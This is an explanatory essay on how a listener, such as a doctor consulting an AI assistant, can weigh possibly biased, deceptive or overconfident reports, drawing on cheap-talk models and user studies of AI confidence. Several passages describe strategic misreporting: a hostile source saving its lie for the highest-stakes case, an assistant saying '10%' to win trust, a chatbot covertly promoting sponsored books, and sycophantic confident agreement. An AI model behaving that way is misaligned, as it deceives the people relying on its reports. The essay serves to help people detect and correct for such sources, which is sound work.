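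A record of accurate reports is weaker evidence of honesty when the source may be hostile. If one discovered lie would end its influence, a hostile source does best to save the lie for the case where it gains the most, and until then its reports look the same as an honest source's. A thousand accurate answers about routine patients are then weak evidence that the source will be honest in the one case where a large sum depends on the answer. They are better evidence when the source would lose more from being discovered than it could gain from lying now.

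A lie is also hard to discover when honest sources make mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to people with noisy inside information about assets. Because an honest announcement can turn out wrong, opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without being fully found out. In the doctor's case, if the source is either honest or reverses every report, a "90%" about a patient who turns out to be healthy lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.31. One later report that turns out right brings it back to 0.80.

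People seem to give up some possible gains to protect their credibility. In an experiment by Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020, *Fool Me Once*), a leader had private information about an investment and could recommend it to followers. The leader often had more to gain from the investment than the followers did. Leaders held back some recommendations that might have been profitable for them, so that followers would believe later ones.

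### Honest sources that avoid sounding biased

Concern for reputation can also make an honest source misreport. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, studies an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants, but whom the listener suspects of bias towards one side. The adviser reports on two decisions in turn, and the listener learns the outcome of the first before hearing about the second. A biased adviser wants the listener's belief to be as high as possible. When only one decision is left, advisers have no reputation to protect, and Morris's formula for the listener's belief is the one that gives the 0.77 above.

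A report of "90%" lowers the doctor's trust in the assistant even if the patient turns out to be sick, because sources that inflate their reports say "90%" more often than honest ones do. In the example, trust falls from 0.80 to 0.78 if the patient is sick and to 0.29 if the patient is healthy, whereas a report of "10%" raises it to 1 in both cases. An honest assistant with a credence of 90% could therefore gain influence over the next patient's treatment by saying "10%" about this one.

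Suppose inflating sources always say "90%" and the doctor expects honest ones to be truthful. The honest assistant should then lie to gain trust only if the next decision matters more than about 42 times as much as the present one. Morris measures harm by the squared distance between the listener's belief and the outcome. By that measure, a false "10%" adds 0.62 to the expected harm on the present patient, while the extra trust reduces the expected harm on the next patient by 0.015.

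Later decisions can together matter that much, though, and misreporting encourages more misreporting. Suppose honest assistants replaced a third of their "90%" reports with "10%". A "10%" would then support a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.10, and "90%" would be a stronger sign of inflation than before. A false "10%" would also mislead the doctor less, which makes it more tempting. Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough, the first report conveys no information.

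Listeners still have reason to care about motives, because their suspicion also restrains biased advisers and helps to identify them. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm. The result depends on the adviser having no other reason to be accurate. Honest reports are easier to sustain if the adviser values telling the truth for its own sake, or can later prove what it knew. Morris also assumes that the listener can't promise to reward advice that turns out to be right, as a scoring rule does.

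Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, reach a related conclusion about financial analysts, some of whom want to inform investors while others have different incentives. Any uncertainty about those incentives prevents analysts from revealing everything they know. Broad categories, like brokerage ratings, arise in equilibrium, much as intervals do when the listener knows the source's bias. Analysts who share investors' interests can credibly convey bad news under some conditions, but can never credibly convey good news.

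Share prices fit this pattern. In a model by Blanes i Vidal (2003), investors react more to bad news than to good news from an analyst who may be too optimistic, and the difference grows as they become more suspicious. A large database of earnings forecasts supported both predictions. The doctor in the example should react likewise. If the doctor's trust is 0.8, a report of "10%" moves the doctor's belief by 40 points and a report of "90%" moves it by 27. If trust is 0.5, the reports move it by 40 and 13 points. When an assistant's maker sells kidney tests, the assistant's advice not to test is stronger evidence than its advice to test.

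### Sources that may know nothing

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who know the truth and hide it, from bullshitters, who pay no attention to it, and called bullshit the greater enemy of truth. In *Bayesian Bullshit*, Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) test this claim in the cheap-talk model described earlier, but allow for a source that knows nothing. An ignorant source just wants the listener's belief to be as high or as low as possible.

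The table applies their formulas to a bias of 0.2, at which an informed source can send only two useful messages, "low" and "high". The loss is the listener's average squared error.

| Source | An informed source says "high" above | Belief after "low" | Belief after "high" | Listener's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always informed | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.061 |
| 20% chance of ignorance, wants a high belief | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.067 |
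| 20% chance of ignorance, wants a low belief | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.057 |

An ignorant source that wants the listener to hold a high belief always says "high", and it would gain nothing from learning the truth. The informed source already overuses "high", and the ignorant source makes that message even less informative, so Frankfurt's complaint holds. An ignorant source that wants a low belief always says "low". This makes "low" weaker evidence, so the informed source is more willing to send it. The two messages then divide the scale more evenly, which helps the listener more than the ignorant source's noise hurts.

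The benefit depends on the informed source being heavily biased. At a bias of 0.12, the same 20% chance that the source is ignorant and wants a low belief raises the listener's loss from 0.035 to 0.048. Srivastava and colleagues also find that more detailed messages can leave the informed source worse off. With a bias of 0.05 and a high enough chance of ignorance, it does better with two messages than with three. The table's second row covers an assistant that inflates its confidence out of ignorance and whose maker also profits from high numbers.

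### Correcting reports from past data

A doctor with enough past reports and outcomes doesn't need to know the source's motives. If patients reported at 90% turned out to be sick 77% of the time, the doctor can read "90%" as 77%. *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models* (Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi, 2020) describes a more elaborate correction for experts' estimates of a quantity, using a statistical model in which an expert's bias can vary with the quantity's true value.

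The right probability depends on whose record the doctor uses. The figure of 77% is right for a new assistant drawn from a population in which 80% are honest, but it is always wrong for a particular assistant, whose "90%" comes true either 90% or 50% of the time. The doctor can soon tell which from that assistant's own record, because each "90%" about a healthy patient divides the odds that the assistant is honest by ten, while each one about a sick patient lowers them by only 10%.

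Correcting a source's reports using past data works only if the source still behaves as it did when the data were collected. A new version of the model, a different mix of patients or a larger stake can each make the correction unreliable. Even without such changes, a source can misreport and still have a good calibration record.

### Comparing sources

A second opinion helps to the extent that its errors and motives are independent of the first's. If two assistants both report "90%" and each has an 80% chance of being honest, the doctor's conclusion should depend on which errors and motives they share.

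| The second assistant | Probability of disease after two "90%" reports |
|---|---|
| Is a copy of the first with the same evidence | 0.77 |
| Has its own evidence, but is honest exactly when the first is | 0.80 |
| Has its own evidence and independent motives | 0.92 |
| Has its own evidence and, if dishonest, always says "10%" | 0.97 |

In the last row, the second assistant spoke against the only interest it might have had, which proves it is honest. A doctor who suspects that a test maker's assistant inflates risks could therefore also ask an insurer's assistant, which might understate them. If both report 90%, or both report 10%, the doctor can be fairly confident.

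Adding more assistants of the kind in the second row eventually weakens the evidence if they all say "90%". Ten such reports would support a probability of only 0.71. Honest assistants with separate evidence would rarely be unanimous, even about a sick patient, so unanimity suggests that they are all inflating their reports.

Easwaran and colleagues suggest a rough adjustment for partly dependent sources. If five opinions are worth about three independent ones, the listener gives each a weight of 3/5, used as an exponent in their formula. The listener has to estimate the dependence, and may have little basis for doing so when the sources are models trained on similar data.

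### Asking for evidence that the listener can check

A source that can't fake its evidence can still choose what to show. Suppose the assistant has a laboratory result for 80% of patients, and each result supports a disease probability of either 90% or 10%. If its maker wants the doctor to think disease is likely, the assistant will show high results and withhold low ones. A high result supports 90%, because the doctor can read it. Silence supports 0.28/(0.28 + 0.92) = 0.23, since it could mean a low result or no result. If the doctor knew that the assistant always had a result, silence would mean the result was low.

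The doctor therefore needs to be able to verify the evidence and to have some idea of what else the assistant could have shown. A citation that supports the assistant's answer is weaker evidence if the assistant could have picked it from hundreds.

Asking a second biased source for evidence may or may not help. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show that if sources face no direct expense or penalty for showing or hiding evidence, each discloses exactly what it would have disclosed alone. If hiding evidence does carry an expense or penalty, sources disclose more when there are others. Their example is Honda's $70 million fine in 2015 for failing to report deaths and injuries. A source that hides bad evidence expects the others to undo some of the benefit, so hiding is less often worth the risk of a fine.

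If showing evidence takes time or money, the effect reverses. A source with mildly favourable evidence can withhold it and rely on the others to correct the listener's low opinion. Each source then discloses less, and the listener can end up worse off with two sources than with one, even when the two have opposite biases.

### Testing answers for consistency

The doctor can also ask the assistant how likely it is that the patient does not have kidney disease. An honest source with a credence of 90% in the disease will answer "10%", while a source that answers "90%" to every question will contradict itself. If such questions would expose half of all inflating sources, a report of "90%" from an assistant that passes the test supports a probability of kidney disease of 0.82 instead of 0.77.

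The gain depends on how many dishonest sources would fail. A source that pretends throughout that the patient's blood test was positive will pass any consistency test, because consistent lies satisfy the same rules of probability as consistent beliefs. The consistency test is stronger if the source can't tell which answers the listener will compare. The doctor can question an AI system in separate conversations, which is hard to do with a human adviser who remembers the first question.

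Inconsistency can also indicate why a source is wrong. Stock analysts' recommendations are too favourable on average, either because analysts gain from favourable ones or because they are genuinely too optimistic. Malmendier and Shanthikumar developed a "two-tongues metric" that detects strategic distortion, including some that the usual signs of a conflict of interest miss. The doctor also needs to distinguish strategic distortion from honest error. An assistant that believes its own "90%" should give a hospital and an insurer the same number, while one that adapts to its audience may not.

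### Planning for the worst case

A doctor who can't put a single number on the chance of honesty can instead choose the rule that keeps the worst-case expected penalty lowest. Under the earlier penalties for kidney tests, a doctor should order a test if the probability of disease is above a threshold t. If the chance of honesty is between 0.5 and 0.9, the doctor gets the lowest worst-case penalty by assuming 0.5 and reading "90%" as 0.63. For any threshold above 10%, the expected penalty is then no higher if the source is more honest than assumed. But a doctor with a threshold of 70% will not order the test, although the right probability could be as high as 0.83.

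Worst-case reasoning is useful only if the doctor can rule out the worst sources. If the assistant might know nothing, or might reverse half its reports, no way of using its answers can guarantee a better result than ignoring them.

The doctor should also settle on a rule before hearing the report. Suppose the prior is 20% and the threshold is 30%, so the doctor would not order a test without a report. The assistant's evidence is as strong as before, but the assistant may reverse any share of its reports, from none to all. After a report of either "90%" or "10%", the probability of disease could be anywhere from 3% to 69%, depending on that share. If the doctor waits until after the report to compare worst cases, not testing looks more dangerous, because the patient might have a 69% chance of disease. The doctor will then order the test whatever the assistant says, and would have done better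 not to ask.

### When to ignore the report

Sobel's later paper, *Lying and deception in games*, points out that a listener who ignores a message can't be deceived by it. But ignoring an assistant that is probably honest wastes information. With a trust of 0.8, a doctor who weighs each report correctly has an average Brier score of 0.143, compared with 0.154 for one who copies the reports and 0.25 for one who stays at 50%.

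If a source is either honest or inflates its reports, copying them does better than ignoring them only when the chance of honesty is above 50%. If it is either honest or reverses every report, the chance has to be above 75%. Below those levels, a doctor who can't or won't discount the reports is better off not asking for them. The receivers in Cai and Wang's experiment were in this position when their interests were furthest from the senders'.

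A doctor who discounts reports correctly can't lose on average by listening to a source whose behaviour is fixed, because the correct weight for a worthless report is zero. The report may still not be worth asking for. For example, if the doctor would operate only at a probability of 85% or more, and trusts the assistant at 0.8, neither answer can lead to an operation.

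## How do people respond to an AI system's stated confidence?

A listener can weigh a report of "85%" correctly only if they know what the number refers to. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots for *When Should I Trust This?* Some took a percentage to be the chance that the response was right, which is how scoring rules and calibration measures treat it. Others took it to be the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked, so the user didn't need to. Several people switched between interpretations during the interview.

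Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least monthly. For health advice, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot is not confident. But asking for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at its sources.

In the main experiment, 5,151 people each saw one screenshot of a right or wrong answer about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most answers carried an indicator of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a remark about how far sources agreed. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers 3.62, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The gap between right and wrong answers was just as small. The researchers had assigned the indicator without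 regard to whether the answer was right, so largely ignoring it was the best response, though participants couldn't have known that.

After Warren and colleagues revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator made no significant difference to trust, while correctness made a difference of almost two standard deviations. Trust fell slightly more among people who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low confidence (0.57 points compared with 0.41). The researchers think people judge confident errors especially harshly, though some of the gap could be the indicator's early boost to trust wearing off. Participants saw only one answer and made no decision based on it, so the experiment can't show how trust develops with use.

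### Judging an answer by its wording

When a chatbot gives no confidence figure, users have to judge its answer from the wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this with GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Confidence figures computed from the models' token probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one in 75% to 78% of pairs. The participants' estimates did so in only 59% or 60% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

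In a second experiment, with 179 people, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' estimates rose with each step up in stated confidence. They also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations made people no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's token-based confidence. In those cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39%. A truthful warning is of limited use to someone who has no better answer and no way to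 look for one, unlike a doctor who can order a test.

### Words and numbers

People rely less on an AI system when it hedges, but this doesn't always make them more accurate. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites a study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong suggestions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a finding that hedging made people accept less advice without making them more accurate. These results could both hold if hedges lead people to reject some right answers along with the wrong ones.

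Most of Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact. In the experiment, though, initial trust was lowest for percentages. A model can also overstate its confidence more in numbers than in words. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, and in 80% when it answered with a number.

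More detailed displays of uncertainty don't necessarily help people catch an AI's errors. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing uncertainty for individual tokens made people agree with the AI more but didn't make them better at detecting its errors. A single indicator for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

An AI system's confidence can also change how confident users are in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated this confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was very certain and 5.6 when it was not. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people who are already overconfident, but less confident than the AI, become worse calibrated when their confidence moves towards the AI's.

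### Noticing that a source is overconfident

Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that current models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A user who subtracted the same number of points from every stated confidence would therefore correct too little on hard tasks and worsen the underconfidence on the easiest ones.

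Few people seem to notice overconfidence unaided. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 26% of the people in the 80% group recognised that the AI was overconfident. The whole group followed wrong advice at a rate of 41%, compared with 28% for people with the calibrated AI, and the AI's help raised their accuracy by 7 points instead of 12.

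Inattention may not be the main reason. Participants in this experiment didn't learn the outcomes, and even someone who learned every outcome and kept a perfect tally would need to see about 84 photographs before a ten-point gap between confidence and accuracy was twice its standard error.

In a second experiment, also with 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence, and they followed wrong advice less often. But they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before. They rejected good advice more often and did no better overall.

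### Learning to correct the number

With enough feedback, people can correct for a source's overconfidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to each make 50 judgements about whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour in a set of dots. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. Participants learned after every judgement whether the AI had been right. The table shows how often their judgements were correct.

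| The AI's confidence | First ten judgements | Last ten judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

When the AI's stated confidence was too high, participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end. In that group, a stated 75% meant roughly an even chance of being right. In the researchers' model of the learning process, the average participant came to treat about 66% as an even chance, so people corrected most of the exaggeration. Easwaran and colleagues suggest this kind of break-even correction for optimistic sources.

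The reversed signal was much harder, and 44% of participants in that group never learned to read it backwards.

Participants also learned far more from each outcome than users of a real chatbot would, because the experiment was designed to make the AI's confidence higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in more than 99% of pairs. The figure was 75% to 78% for the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested. The experiment shows that people can correct for inflated confidence, but it doesn't establish whether they do so in ordinary use.

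### How trust falls after confident errors

An early study suggests that people trust an AI less after seeing it make confident errors. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar et al., 2023) reports an experiment that collected about 18,000 bets of up to ten cents on whether a simulated AI was right. Participants saw 60 answers, each with a confidence score, and learned the outcome after every bet. For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong and had confidence scores of 70% or more. This group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for a group that saw no such run. Its bets were no higher on the last 20 answers than on the ones before. Five right answers with low confidence reduced bets by less.

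A single confident error had no clear effect, and seven or nine lowered bets no further than five did. Some loss of trust is reasonable after five confident errors in fifteen answers. But the confidence scores then became as informative as before, and participants who had seen the errors earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 for the others. Their distrust cost them money, though it would also discourage a source from inflating its confidence.

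### When nobody reveals the answer

People seem to withdraw trust only when someone tells them the advice was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In one experiment, 203 students each discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for whatever answer the researchers assigned. On the first four questions, it was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure of. The table shows how often GPT-4.5 changed the student's mind on that question.

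| | Right four times before | Wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned each answer | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant, so four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce students' trust in the assistant. During the first four conversations, it persuaded students 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. They did resist some of its false claims, but without feedback they had no confirmation that they were right to do so.

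People's trust in AI advice also started high. In another experiment, GPT-5 changed people's minds in 83% of first conversations where they disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. A record of good advice did not raise this figure significantly.

Even with feedback, people couldn't tell why the assistant was wrong. Students who had seen it fail four times thought it was about as likely to be making mistakes as to be following instructions to mislead them. A listener should treat a mistaken source differently from one instructed to mislead. Jones and colleagues varied only the assistant's accuracy, not its stated confidence, so their results are indirect evidence about inflated confidence.

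People without feedback may rely on poor substitutes, such as an adviser's confident agreement. Jones and colleagues cite earlier work by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. Trusting these advisers works if the listener is usually right, but it also lets a sycophantic source gain trust by agreeing confidently.

### Discounting a source with a known bias

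Users who can't see outcomes could still discount a source whose motives they know. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 British adults in which a chatbot argued for a policy. The chatbot shifted people's support by 12.6 points out of 100. Labeling the content as AI-generated made no difference, but disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. Some shift may have been justified, because the chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence. So the experiment shows that people discount a source they know is biased, but not whether they discount it by the right amount.

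A weaker disclosure had little effect on shoppers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,012 readers each chose an e-book to keep. They had randomly picked a fifth of the books as "sponsored". When a chatbot secretly promoted these books, 61.2% of people chose one, and fewer than one in four noticed any bias. With a warning and "Sponsored" labels, 55.5% still chose one, which was not a significant change. Because the sponsored books were picked at random, the promotion was no evidence that a book would suit the reader. But a slightly worse novel does little harm, and people might be more careful with medical advice.

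### Why inflated confidence escapes its penalty

Participants in laboratory studies get immediate, unambiguous feedback without having to look for it. Jones and colleagues point out that people usually ask chatbots about things they don't already know, which makes errors hard for them to spot. The consequences of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear and have many causes, and some questions never get a clear answer. A user who learns the truth about one answer in 20 would need 1,000 answers to get the 50 outcomes that Li and Steyvers' participants saw in about nine minutes, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

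Rare feedback also makes exaggeration more rewarding. In the earlier formula for a source rewarded for sounding sure, the best report rises further above the source's credence as listeners check fewer answers. The formula assumes a Brier penalty. Real users don't apply one, but checking less often weakens whatever penalty they do apply.

High confidence can also lead people to check less. Warren and colleagues' interviewees said they would use a confidence indicator to decide how much research to do themselves. Suppose two assistants each give correct answers for 70 of 100 patients. One says "70%" every time, so the doctor checks half of its answers and finds 15 errors. The other says "95%" every time, so the doctor checks ten and finds three. If the doctor assumes the unchecked answers were right, the truthful assistant seems to be right 85% of the time. The inflating one seems to be right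 97% of the time, which fits its claim of 95%. The doctor should count only the checked answers. If each answer really had a 95% chance of being right, three or more errors in ten would happen only about 1% of the time.
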